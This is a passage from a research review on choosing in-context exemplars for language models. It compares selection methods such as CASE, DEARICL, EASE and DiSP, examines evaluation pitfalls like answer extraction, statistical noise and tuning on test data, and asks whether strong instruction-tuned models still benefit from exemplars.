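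CASE keeps a list of the ten best sets so far and a shortlist of five challengers. In each round, it does the following:

1. If the best challenger's predicted accuracy is at least that of the weakest set on the list, the two swap places.
2. CASE draws five new sets at random and keeps the five most promising among these and the old challengers.
3. It finds the listed set $b$ and the challenger $s$ that are hardest to tell apart, using the gap index $B(s,b)=\hat\rho(s)-\hat\rho(b)+W(s,b)$. Here $\hat\rho$ is the current prediction and $W$ is its uncertainty.
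4. It runs the model with whichever set would most reduce the uncertainty about that pair, and updates the weights.

The search ends when the gap index falls to 0.1. Suppose the challenger's predicted accuracy is 0.72, the listed set's is 0.75 and the uncertainty is 0.20. The index is 0.72 − 0.75 + 0.20 = 0.17, so the search continues. If more trials cut the uncertainty to 0.10, the index falls to 0.07 and the search stops.

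With 20 validation questions, each trial takes 20 calls. On GSM8K, CASE needed 480 calls, or 24 trials, while EXPLORA needed 3,619 calls. On TabMWP, a set of maths problems about tables, CASE needed 1,420 calls and EXPLORA needed 9,986. On AquaRat (the algebra benchmark called AQUA above), CASE needed slightly more calls than EXPLORA. Accuracy on 20 questions is a rough measure, with a standard error of about 10 points when the true accuracy is 70%.

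Purohit and colleagues used Mistral-7B to choose the exemplar sets, then used them to prompt GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows its accuracy with five exemplars. FinQA has questions about financial reports.

| Selection | GSM8K | AquaRat | TabMWP | FinQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 67.0% | 38.2% | 57.1% | 47.5% | 59.8% |
| Random | 67.8% | 49.8% | 55.9% | 53.7% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 53.1% | 52.8% | 78.0% | 52.7% | 81.8% |
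| MMR | 54.4% | 51.2% | 77.3% | 49.9% | 82.9% |
| EXPLORA | 77.9% | 53.5% | 83.1% | 59.5% | 85.7% |
| CASE | 79.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 84.5% |

CASE scored within about two points of EXPLORA. On four of the datasets, it beat nearest neighbours by 2 to 7 points and MMR by 2 to 10 points, and on GSM8K it beat both by more than 25. The GSM8K lead is hard to believe because nearest neighbours scored 14 points below the zero-shot prompt there, whereas in the tests by Ye, Iyer and colleagues they did slightly better than random exemplars. When the model sampled several answers and took the most common one, nearest neighbours rose from 53.1% to 80.2%, so something other than the choice of exemplars probably kept the score low.

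The lead was smaller in a later comparison. In *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning* (2026), V, Levi and Anand tested EXPLORA and CASE, both of which V had worked on, again on Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, MMR scored 66.5%, CASE 67.0% and EXPLORA 69.9%. CASE led MMR by 0.2 points on AquaRat and trailed it by 3.5 on English-to-Chinese translation.

CASE's formula adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent two exemplars that help more together than apart. DEARICL, by V and colleagues, replaces the formula with a small neural network. The network takes the query's embedding and the average embedding of a set's exemplars, and learns to rank sets by how well the language model answers with them. Its training data comes from the bandit search, with an emphasis on sets that are hard to tell apart. For each new query, the network ranks the sets that the search shortlisted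 in a few milliseconds.

DEARICL scored 75.7% on GSM8K with Llama-3.2-3B, against 70.0% for a version of CASE that searches afresh for every query. The reported gains of 8% to 16% over that version are relative, equivalent to 5.7 to 7.6 percentage points. DEARICL's search took 2,600 calls on GSM8K, compared with 10,200 for CASE. But 10,200 is 21 times what CASE needed in its own paper, so the number of calls depends heavily on the set-up. One difference is that V and colleagues scored each trial by how closely the model's text matched the reference solution, not by whether the answer was right.

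The largest models in these two studies are probably GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, though OpenAI has not published their sizes. GPT-4o-mini scored 91.1% on GSM8K with CASE and 94.8% with DEARICL's fixed set. The studies report zero-shot baselines only for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.2-3B, so they can't show whether the searches helped GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model. Other researchers have since retested EXPLORA and vote-k on newer models.

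### The order of the exemplars

Five exemplars can appear in 120 orders and eight in 40,320. Order had a large effect on the small GPT-3 that Zhao and colleagues tested. The effect was much smaller for code-davinci-002 on GSM8K, but still about as large as the effect of using MMR instead of nearest neighbours. If a comparison of selection methods uses a single order, one set can therefore look better just because its order was lucky.

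Most selectors order exemplars by a simple rule, such as putting the best match next to the query. *Prompt Optimization with EASE?* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces EASE, which searches over the order as well as the exemplars. EASE embeds the whole sequence of exemplars as one text, so the embedding depends on their order. A neural network learns to predict validation accuracy from that embedding. At each step, EASE tries the sequence with the highest sum of predicted accuracy and a bonus for uncertainty, so it also explores unfamiliar sequences. Before choosing, it discards sequences whose exemplars, taken together, are far from the validation questions.

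With GPT-3.5 Turbo, five exemplars and 165 trials, EASE scored best or tied for best on 17 of 19 simple language tasks, such as finding rhymes or sorting words. Random search, which kept the best of 165 random sequences, did so on nine. It also tries different orders, so the comparison shows that EASE searches more efficiently, but not how much EASE gains from order. These scores are accuracy on the validation questions that guided the search, so they are inflated for every method that searches. Wu and colleagues report that the test scores, in an appendix, support the same conclusions on their harder tasks.

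The harder tasks have rules the model can't already know, such as an unstated formula that turns 117 into −462. On these tasks, EASE reached 80.0%, compared with 66.7% for random search and 71.7% for a search among exemplars similar to the validation questions. Wu and colleagues suspected that selection matters less the more a model knows about the task, so they fine-tuned Vicuna, an open model, on three tasks. EASE's lead over random search started at 3 to 10 points and shrank to about zero during training. This is direct evidence that the benefit of a careful search can disappear as a model learns a task. However, the main experiments have no zero-shot baseline, so they don't show whether the exemplars also stopped helping.

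An instruction can provide some of the same benefit as exemplars. When EASE searched for an instruction along with the exemplars, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 56.7% on a task of naming the category that listed items belong to. On the formula task, with a tenth of the pool's answers made wrong, the joint search lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 45.0%.

Batch-ICL avoids order effects by giving the model each exemplar in a separate pass.

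### Predicting success before running the prompt

Judging whether a given prompt will work may be easier than finding the best one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a selector called DiSP on this idea in *Easier to Judge than to Find*. They run the model on each training query with many random sets of one exemplar per class and record how often it answers correctly. One small classifier learns to predict a query's difficulty from its text. Others learn to predict whether a particular set will lead to a correct answer on a particular query.

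For a new query, DiSP draws random sets and uses the first one that its classifier accepts. It draws more sets for harder queries, and if the classifier accepts none, DiSP uses a random set and flags the answer as risky. The language model answers only once per query.

On five text-classification datasets, Llama-3-8B averaged 66.4% zero-shot, 73.3% with random exemplars, 74.8% with BM25 and 77.6% with DiSP. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 69.8%, 77.8%, 80.5% and 82.9%. For both models, random exemplars alone gave more than half of DiSP's gain over zero-shot prompting. The study tested only these two models and included no reasoning tasks.

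The random trials also show how many queries the choice of exemplars can affect. The table groups the test queries by how often Llama-3-8B answered them correctly over 1,000 random exemplar sets.

| Dataset | Almost always correct | Depends on the set | Almost never correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 64.4% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| SST-2 | 94.0% | 0.7% | 5.3% |
| SST-5 | 43.7% | 17.9% | 38.4% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 81.5% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
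| MNLI (inference) | 62.9% | 11.2% | 25.8% |

Choosing among random exemplar sets can do little for queries outside the middle column, which contains fewer than 1% of SST-2 queries. Retrieved neighbours might still help with some queries in the last column, because the trials used only random exemplars. A model may also need exemplars to answer an easy query. Among the MNLI queries that DiSP classed as easy, Llama-3-8B answered 82.1% correctly with exemplars and 56.4% without.

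### What a fixed set gives up

The main versions of CASE and EASE choose one set of exemplars for the whole task. A fixed set saves computation. Wu and colleagues point out that it also exposes fewer examples to the company that runs the model, which matters when the data is private. However, the set may lack what a particular query needs.

A fixed exemplar set loses the most accuracy when a task has more labels than the prompt has exemplars. Ten exemplars can show at most ten of the 77 banking intents. In tests by Xin and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B classified 67.7% of banking requests correctly with the fixed set from vote-k and UCS, and 91.6% when a DPP with UCS chose ten exemplars for each request.

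DEARICL gives a closer comparison for reasoning because the same search produces both its fixed set and its per-query sets. V and colleagues ran the search with Llama-3.2-3B and also gave the resulting exemplars to two other models. The R1 distillation is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek-R1. Each cell in the table gives the score with the fixed set, then the score with per-query selection. The translation score measures similarity to a reference translation.

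| Model | GSM8K | AquaRat | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.9 → 75.7 | 50.0 → 55.1 | 68.8 → 78.9 |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 86.1 → 88.4 | 70.5 → 74.4 | 79.3 → 81.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.8 → 94.7 | 77.2 → 81.9 | 86.3 → 92.4 |

On GSM8K, the advantage of per-query selection shrinks from 5.8 points on the weakest model to nothing on GPT-4o-mini, which has little room left to improve. On AquaRat it stays between 4 and 5 points on all three models, but that is only 10 to 13 of the 254 test questions. The 1,000-token limit on answers may also have cut off some of the R1 distillation's longer solutions.

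## What can make a selection method look better than it is?

Many selection methods outperform the alternatives by only a few points, and a flaw in an experiment can easily produce a gap that large.

### Reading the answer

Language models answer maths problems in free text, so a script has to find the final answer before marking it. The open-source evaluation frameworks OpenCompass and Open-Instruct take the last number in the text when they score GSM8K. Cheng and colleagues found that this rule gives zero-shot prompts scores that are too low. Their prompts told the model to put its final answer inside the typesetting command `\boxed{}`, but the last number in the text is not always the boxed one. In one case the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the script recorded 12.

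A script that takes the last number in a response as the answer can make few-shot prompting look better than it is. If each exemplar ends with "So the answer is" and a number, the model tends to end the same way, so the last number is its answer. With this script, few-shot prompts consistently beat zero-shot ones. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box, zero-shot prompting beat every few-shot setting, but they had corrected only the zero-shot scores, which favoured zero-shot prompting. When they later used the corrected script for all prompts, exemplars still improved the stronger models' scores little or not at all.

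Cheng and colleagues masked the exemplars in stages to see what they had contributed under the old script. They first replaced each exemplar's question with "xxx", then masked the worked solution too, leaving only the closing phrase "So the answer is ...", and finally masked that phrase as well. Accuracy fell at each stage and returned to the zero-shot level once everything was masked. The closing phrase helped even without a question or a solution, and it can only have taught the model how to end its answer. The earlier drops are harder to interpret, since masking a solution removes an example of both reasoning and layout.

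Exemplars don't always prevent these errors. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares the last-number script with human readers on GSM8K, using prompts with five exemplars.

| Model | Human readers | Last-number script |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.2% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 91.7% | 89.6% |
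| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.6% | 80.4% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 42.2% | 41.5% |

Most of the extraction errors occurred because models added information after the answer, and a few came from trivial mismatches such as "24.0" for 24. The script puts Claude 3 Opus nine points behind Llama 3 70B, while human readers put it four points ahead. Selection methods that draw on the same pool show the model examples in much the same format, so faulty extraction probably distorts comparisons between these methods less than comparisons with a zero-shot prompt.

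### How far two prompts differ by chance

Cheng and colleagues also checked which questions LLaMA-3.1-8B got wrong on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, with no exemplars and with eight.

| | Eight-shot right | Eight-shot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-shot right** | 1,045 | 91 |
| **Zero-shot wrong** | 92 | 91 |

Accuracy was almost identical with no exemplars (86.1%) and with eight (86.2%). But the two prompts gave different results on 183 questions, or 14% of the test, split 92 to 91. If adding exemplars changes the results on that many questions, two prompts will show some gap in accuracy even when neither is better.

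The size of that gap follows from a standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for comparing two models on the same questions. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the eight-shot prompt got question $i$ right, −1 if only the zero-shot prompt did, and 0 otherwise. The average of the $d_i$ is the accuracy gap, here 1/1,319. Because this average is so close to zero, the variance of $d_i$ is almost exactly the share of questions on which the prompts differed:

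$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{183/1319}{1319}}\approx 0.0103.$$

The standard error is therefore about 1.0 point. By convention, a gap must exceed about two standard errors before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so a gain of less than 2 points in a single GSM8K comparison is weak evidence that the method helps.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. The variance of the difference between two models is usually about $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of them. At 86% accuracy, this gives a standard error of 0.95 points, close to the figure above.

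The table applies the 14% disagreement rate to other benchmarks. The true rate varies with the model and the task, so the table's figures are rough guides.

| Test set | Questions | Standard error | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.5 points | 1.1 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.0 points | 2.1 points |
| AquaRat | 254 | 2.3 points | 4.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 2.6 points | 5.3 points |
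| AIME 2026 | 30 | 6.8 points | 13.6 points |

Ye, Iyer and colleagues got an average gain of about 1.1 points from MMR's diversity term, which is about one standard error on GSM8K. This gain is more trustworthy than one from a single run, because they averaged over four pools and found a gain in eight of nine comparisons.

Some of the noise in a test score comes from which questions are in the test, and some comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Asking each question several times and averaging reduces only the noise from varying answers. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. In that case, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

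Cheng and colleagues avoided random answers by having the model always pick the most probable next token. Miller advises against using this method to reduce noise. A question the model would get right 60% of the time may then come out right every time, and one it would get right 40% of the time may always come out wrong. Repeated runs no longer vary at random, but results differ more from question to question, so the score depends more on which questions are in the test.

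Random variation in the test questions can also look like an effect of the exemplars. Purohit and colleagues split each test set into ten parts and measured the robustness of each method's exemplars by the spread of accuracy across the parts. On GSM8K, the spread was 3.5 points for CASE, 4.0 for MMR and 6.4 for the worst method. If the parts are equal, each has about 132 questions. Sampling that many questions would by itself give a method with CASE's 79.9% accuracy a spread of 3.5 points, so CASE's spread isn't evidence that its exemplars are robust.

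### A lucky or unlucky draw

Random exemplars are the usual baseline, but a single random set may be unusually good or bad. *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) tried 30 random sets of four exemplars with GPT-2. On three of the four tasks, the worst set did worse than guessing. On TREC, it scored 10.0%, while guessing randomly among the six classes would score 16.7%.

In newer models, accuracy depends less on the choice and order of exemplars, but it still varies by as much as many reported gains. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten random sets of exemplars, each in ten orders, on 15 models that ranged from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and included GPT-5 nano. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.2 points across sets and 1.4 points across orders. For GPT-5 nano, both figures were about 1 point. If accuracy is normally distributed with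 a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the best of ten random sets will on average score 3.4 points higher than a typical one.

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They drew exemplars with ten random seeds and gave a 95% confidence interval for each average. For a study that uses only one draw, the standard deviation of a single draw matters more than the uncertainty in a ten-draw average, and it equals 1.4 times the interval's half-width.

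| Model and dataset | Average accuracy | Interval | Spread of single draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, QNLI | 89.6% | ±0.2 | 0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MNLI | 68.9% | ±1.4 | 2.0 points |
| Mistral-7B, SciTail (science questions) | 72.8% | ±2.5 | 3.5 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SciTail | 61.4% | ±4.1 | 5.7 points |

Some of the luck in choosing an exemplar comes from its label. With one exemplar on MNLI, Llama-3.1-8B did significantly better when the label was "entailment" than when it was "neutral" or "contradiction".

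A poor draw of exemplars can also reverse the comparison with zero-shot prompting. *TraceLLM* (2026), a study of linking software requirements, tested five random exemplar sets five times each. Scores varied by 0.03 to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. Some sets clearly beat the zero-shot prompt and others did worse. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples* (2025), exemplars that had done well in many random prompts gave steadier results than random ones, but lower accuracy whenever the prompt held more than one exemplar.

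The random draw of exemplars matters less on some tasks. *S-GRADES* (2026) measured agreement between models' essay scores and human graders' scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Across three random draws, the standard deviation of this agreement was 0.005 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 0.01 for GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout. Three draws are too few to measure the spread precisely, but these standard deviations are much smaller than the swings in the early studies.

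A selection method can also look good because of a lucky choice of template, meaning the words and separators around each exemplar, such as "input:" and "output:" or "text:" and "It is about". *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) tested two selection methods on classification tasks, each with ten random templates and three random seeds. One usually raised average accuracy, but its results varied greatly between templates. The other was more consistent but did worse than random selection. The templates tested may not have included those in the original studies, so the methods may still work as published. But a gain that disappears when the template changes is of little use to people who write their own prompts.

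### Missing baselines and tuned settings

The early studies mostly compared their methods with random exemplars and left out the zero-shot prompt, and some recent work still leaves it out. *PULSE* (Hao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) selects exemplars using features of the model's internal activity that tend to accompany helpful exemplar sets. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.4% with PULSE over prompts of one, two, four and eight exemplars, against 48.3% with the best competing method. The 3-point gain is probably too large to be chance, but the main results include no zero-shot score. Cheng and colleagues measured a zero-shot score of 86.1% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The PULSE experiments probably used the version without that tuning, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to doubt that the gain would carry over to the instruction-tuned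 model.

The competing method that Hao and colleagues call CEIL is also weaker than the original CEIL. It runs a DPP over ordinary pretrained embeddings, without the trained encoders that gave the original most of its gain over EPR.

Choosing settings on the test questions inflates a method's score even when the method has no merit. Li, Wang and colleagues measured this inflation by trying 128 orders of the same exemplars on 500 GSM8K test questions. They recorded the average score over all orders, the score of the order that did best on 1,000 separate development questions, and the best score any order got on the test questions.

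| Model | Average order | Chosen on development questions | Best on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% |
| R1 distillation, 7B | 68.3% | 72.7% | 73.7% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, choosing on the test questions appears to gain 3.8 points, but only 1.1 of them remain when the choice is made on separate data. For the R1 distillation, 4.4 of 5.4 points remain, so tuning can bring real gains. Choosing any setting on the test questions can inflate the measured gain in the same way, including the λ of MMR or CEIL and the number of exemplars.

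Dikaios and colleagues compared zero-shot prompting with the best of eight few-shot set-ups, chosen by score on the evaluation questions. They report a statistically significant gain in 13 of 15 cases. Some gains are far too large to come from picking the best of eight, such as Phi-4-mini's rise from 0.51 to 0.81 in F1 score on MNLI. Gemma-2-9B's rise from 0.887 to 0.896 on QNLI is much less certain. The significance test compares ten draws of exemplars with one zero-shot score on the same questions, so it does not show that the gain would hold on new questions.

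A selection method can look better than it is if it is tuned on labelled validation data that its rivals don't use. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, chose prompts and settings using only the few examples that a few-shot learner is supposed to have. Their two selection rules barely beat random choice and did much worse than selection on a large held-out set. A method that needs a thousand labelled questions for tuning should be compared with methods that use the same thousand.

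### A fair test

A fair test would compare five methods on the same questions: zero-shot prompting with a clear instruction on the answer's format, masked exemplars that show only the format, random exemplars, nearest neighbours, and the new method. Every method would get the same labelled data and the same number of tuning attempts. Researchers would fix all settings, templates and exemplar orders before looking at the test questions. The random baseline would be averaged over at least ten randomly drawn exemplar sets. If scores for single sets have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the average of ten has a standard error of about 0.7.

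The grading script would accept an answer in any reasonable form, and people would check a sample of its decisions for each type of prompt. The model would answer each question several times, and the analysis would use paired differences. If two prompts differ on 14% of questions, it takes about 5,500 questions for a 1-point gain to reach two standard errors. GSM8K alone is too small, but GSM8K and MATH together have 6,319 test questions. The model also needs room to improve, which rules out GSM8K for current frontier models.

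## Do the gains persist in stronger instruction-tuned models?

In the closest thing to such a test, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compared seven selection rules with a zero-shot prompt, using the corrected answer extraction for all of them. They tested instruction-tuned models, which are first trained on raw text and then trained further to follow requests and answer questions.

### Seven selection rules against zero-shot prompting

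The selection rules were random selection, top-k, complexity, a DPP, MMR, EXPLORA, and Fast-Votek, a faster variant of vote-k. Each rule picked eight exemplars with worked solutions from the training set of GSM8K or MATH. The models were from the Qwen2.5 (Alibaba), LLaMA3 (Meta), Gemma2 (Google) and Ministral (Mistral) families, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. Every prompt, with or without exemplars, included an instruction to reason step by step.

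On most combinations of model and benchmark, adding exemplars barely changed accuracy or lowered it, regardless of how they were selected. LLaMA3.1-8B did slightly better with eight exemplars, which Cheng and colleagues attributed to chance.

Tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B varied the number of exemplars. Choosing complex exemplars beat zero-shot prompting in a few GSM8K settings with four or six exemplars, by about 0.2 points, or three questions out of 1,319. In 2022, the same rule had beaten random exemplars by about 6 points on code-davinci-002. On MATH, which is harder, nearly every setting scored below zero-shot prompting.

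The study ran each setting once and did not test a trained retriever such as EPR, so it can't rule out a gain of a point or so on GSM8K. But a gain as large as those of 2022 would have been visible.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on weaker models to see whether their results contradicted earlier research. Exemplars clearly raised the accuracy of LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, both from 2023, and of LLaMA3.2-1B, a very small model from 2024. Qwen2.5-1.5B and LLaMA3.2-3B, also from 2024, did best without exemplars. Size alone does not explain this pattern, since Qwen-7B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-1.5B.

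### Exemplars written by people and by models

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, which they describe as concurrent work. On GSM8K, they tested Mathstral-7B, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, and two general-purpose models. They used only random exemplars and averaged the results over ten runs with different draws.

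| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Eight exemplars from GSM8K | 73.0% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
| Eight exemplars the model wrote itself | 85.5% | 91.5% | 82.0% |

All three models did worse with exemplars from GSM8K's training set than with the five-word instruction. Answer extraction errors don't explain the drop, because fewer than 1% of the answers in the third row were unreadable. Pushkin and colleagues propose that a human-written solution guides the model's reasoning but also distracts it by pushing it to imitate an unfamiliar style and layout. On this account, a model that already reasons well gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

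Exemplars lower Qwen's score by less than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives 83.4% as Qwen's best score with GSM8K exemplars, which is 5 points below its score with the problem alone. But the paper's table lists 87.6% for four exemplars and no instruction about the answer's format, which is only 1 point below.

For the last row of the table, each model attempted all 7,500 training problems with "Let's think step by step", and Pushkin and colleagues kept the solutions that reached the right answer. Exemplars drawn from these were much better than the human-written ones, but they added less than a point over the zero-shot instruction for Qwen and nothing for Mathstral. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the weakest zero-shot reasoning, gained at most 0.6 points with up to eight of its own exemplars and 3 points with 16 (84.4% against 81.4%), the clearest gain in the study.

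On Mathstral, a selection method could therefore beat random GSM8K exemplars by 13 points and only draw level with the five-word instruction.

Cheng and colleagues suspected that ordinary exemplars were too simple for strong models, so they replaced the solutions with ones written by two more capable models: Qwen2.5-Max, a larger relative of the models under test, and DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length. In one of R1's exemplars, a girl and her mother complete a 360-piece puzzle at 4 and 2 pieces per minute. R1 takes several paragraphs to reach the answer of one hour, stopping to reread the question and check its interpretation.

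Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters generally did better with these exemplars than with eight ordinary ones. The exemplars sometimes also beat the zero-shot prompt, as six written by Qwen2.5-Max did for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH. The advantage was too small and irregular to change the overall result, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models did not start checking their own work as R1 does. Exemplars can hurt the performance of models that already reason at length, according to *From Harm to Help* (2025).

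### Do strong models ignore their exemplars?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models "tend to ignore the exemplars" and rely on the instructions. They offer two kinds of evidence.

The first experiment used worked solutions damaged in three ways: half of the tokens replaced with "XXX", all the words shuffled, or every word replaced. In most settings, the three Qwen2.5 models scored about as well with these as with intact solutions. Qwen2.5-72B sometimes scored slightly higher with the "XXX" version than with the intact one.

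The damaged prompts still contained useful material. In the examples Cheng and colleagues print, each exemplar keeps its question and the instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. The intact exemplars had not raised accuracy, so damaging them could not remove a benefit. The experiment shows that these models do not need the solutions and that nonsense barely affects their accuracy. It does not show that the models ignore the solutions, because a model that read every solution and learned nothing new would get the same scores.

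The second kind of evidence is attention. To produce each token, each of a model's attention heads assigns the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues plotted these weights for Qwen2.5-7B and found that they were low on the exemplars and higher on the test question and instructions. Their main figure shows one head in the last layer on one randomly chosen GSM8K question. Other plots average the heads in every layer and also cover MATH, but all of them come from the same model.

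The plots can also mislead because they show each token separately. They convert a weight $a$ into a colour value of about

$$v = 1+\frac{\ln a}{15},$$

with a floor at 0. Suppose 1,000 exemplar tokens each receive a weight of 0.0003 and one token of the instruction receives 0.1. The exemplar tokens get a colour value of 0.46 and the instruction token gets 0.85, so the exemplars look unimportant. Yet together they receive a weight of 0.3, three times as much as the instruction token. Attention in the last layers can also miss indirect effects, since earlier layers may already have copied information from the exemplars into the tokens of the question.

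Several results contradict the literal claim that models ignore exemplars. Under the faulty extraction script, exemplars raised scores because the models copied the exemplars' endings. Cheng and colleagues themselves note that Ministral-8B sometimes imitated the simplified reasoning in its exemplars. When they added exemplars, LLaMA3.1-8B's results changed on 183 GSM8K questions, but this is weaker evidence because almost any change to a prompt alters some answers. In tests by Pushkin and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B scored 86.4% or 91.5% depending on who had written its eight exemplars.

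In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the exemplars' questions while keeping every answer correct. For ProverQA, a set of logic problems in which the model must work out what follows from a list of facts, they added irrelevant facts and shuffled the premises without changing the reasoning. On the hard problems, changing all eight exemplars lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score from 75.0% to 69.7% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 75.2% to 71.5%. Qwen2.5-72B had seemed insensitive to its exemplars in the experiment with damaged solutions. The effect on newer models was smaller. Qwen3.5-27B, released in 2026, fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

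Qiu and colleagues also plotted attention for a sentiment task with 32 exemplars and found strong attention to the exemplars nearest the query. The low attention in Qwen2.5-7B's plots may therefore be specific to mathematics or to that model. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which mainly studied mathematics, likewise found that with enough exemplars a model relies less on what it learned in training and more on the prompt, and that misleading exemplars make its answers unstable.

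The evidence suggests that strong models respond to exemplars, but that worked solutions to school and competition mathematics problems rarely contain anything these models lack.

### Has training replaced the exemplars, or are the benchmarks too easy?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the lost gains to the many step-by-step solutions in recent models' pretraining and post-training data, from which the models may have already learned the reasoning patterns that exemplars once supplied. The paper compares this to human learning, in which novices rely on worked examples and experts rely on what they know.

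The difference between Qwen-7B and the much smaller but newer Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this explanation. So does an experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which the advantage of a careful exemplar search disappeared after they fine-tuned Vicuna on the task.

The quality and length of exemplars can still substantially change the scores of base models, which have not had instruction tuning, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, longer worked solutions generally raised the scores. This suggests that at least part of what exemplars once supplied now comes from later training. Without exemplars, however, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base could occasionally solve difficult problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did substantially worse. Exemplars can also restrict how long a model reasons on hard problems, according to the report,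 and the AliceAI developers switched to zero-shot prompts for those problems.

The rival explanation, that the benchmarks are too easy to leave room for a gain, does not seem to be the whole reason. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, exemplars helped less on MATH, even though the models had more room to improve there.

Logic problems give the opposite result. The table shows the scores Qiu and colleagues report on the hard part of ProverQA, with no exemplars and with eight unaltered ones.

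| Model | Zero-shot | Eight exemplars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 57.8% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5% | 74.5% | +18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3% | 75.0% | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3% | 75.2% | +15.9 |
| Gemma-4-4B | 61.5% | 70.2% | +8.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.3% | 71.5% | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 82.0% | 87.1% | +5.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.3% | 85.9% | −1.4 |

Qwen2.5-72B gained nothing reliable from exemplars in mathematics but almost 16 points here, so a model of its strength can still benefit from them. The three models with the highest zero-shot scores gained much less or lost a little, as the ceiling explanation predicts.

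Room to improve does not guarantee a large gain. Llama-3.1-8B had the most room but gained only 4.8 points, and Qwen3.5-9B had room to gain up to 27 points but lost 1.8. The gain seems to depend on whether the model lacks something the exemplars contain and is capable enough to use it. Part of what the exemplars contain may be the conventions of an unfamiliar task, such as which answers it allows, rather than a way of reasoning.

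*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports a similar but less consistent contrast for base models, counting a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Exemplars lowered Qwen3-8B from 97.7% to 93.0% on GSM8K but raised it from 52.1% to 72.4% on MedCalc, a set of medical calculations. Two other base models, with about 3 billion parameters each, showed the reverse. Llama-3B, for example, rose from 56.7% to 73.9% on GSM8K but fell from 62.1% to 46.4% on MedCalc, where it had plenty of room to improve.

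The two explanations are hard to separate because training that teaches a model a kind of reasoning also raises its zero-shot score. The useful cases are ones where a model knows the type of problem well but still gets many wrong. MATH is such a case for the smaller Qwen2.5 models, and exemplars did not help them there. This result modestly supports the training explanation, but it comes from one benchmark.

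### Exemplars written for each query

The main evidence that stronger models gain more from exemplars comes from *GRAD* (Gabouj, Charaf and colleagues, 2025). GRAD generates new exemplars for each query instead of choosing them from a pool. In the main tests, a copy of the model with extra training writes the exemplars, and the original model uses them to answer.

They trained the writer by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and learns to produce those that earn a high reward. Training repeats four steps:

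1. The writer reads a question and writes exemplars for it, with a limit of 300 tokens in total.
2. The answering model, whose weights stay fixed, reads the exemplars and the question and writes a solution of at most 256 tokens.
3. The method puts the correct answer in place of the model's answer and measures how probable the model finds it.
4. The writer receives a reward based on the result.

The reward has three parts:

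$$\text{reward}=\frac{1}{1+L}+R_{\mathrm{acc}}+\frac{n}{2}.$$

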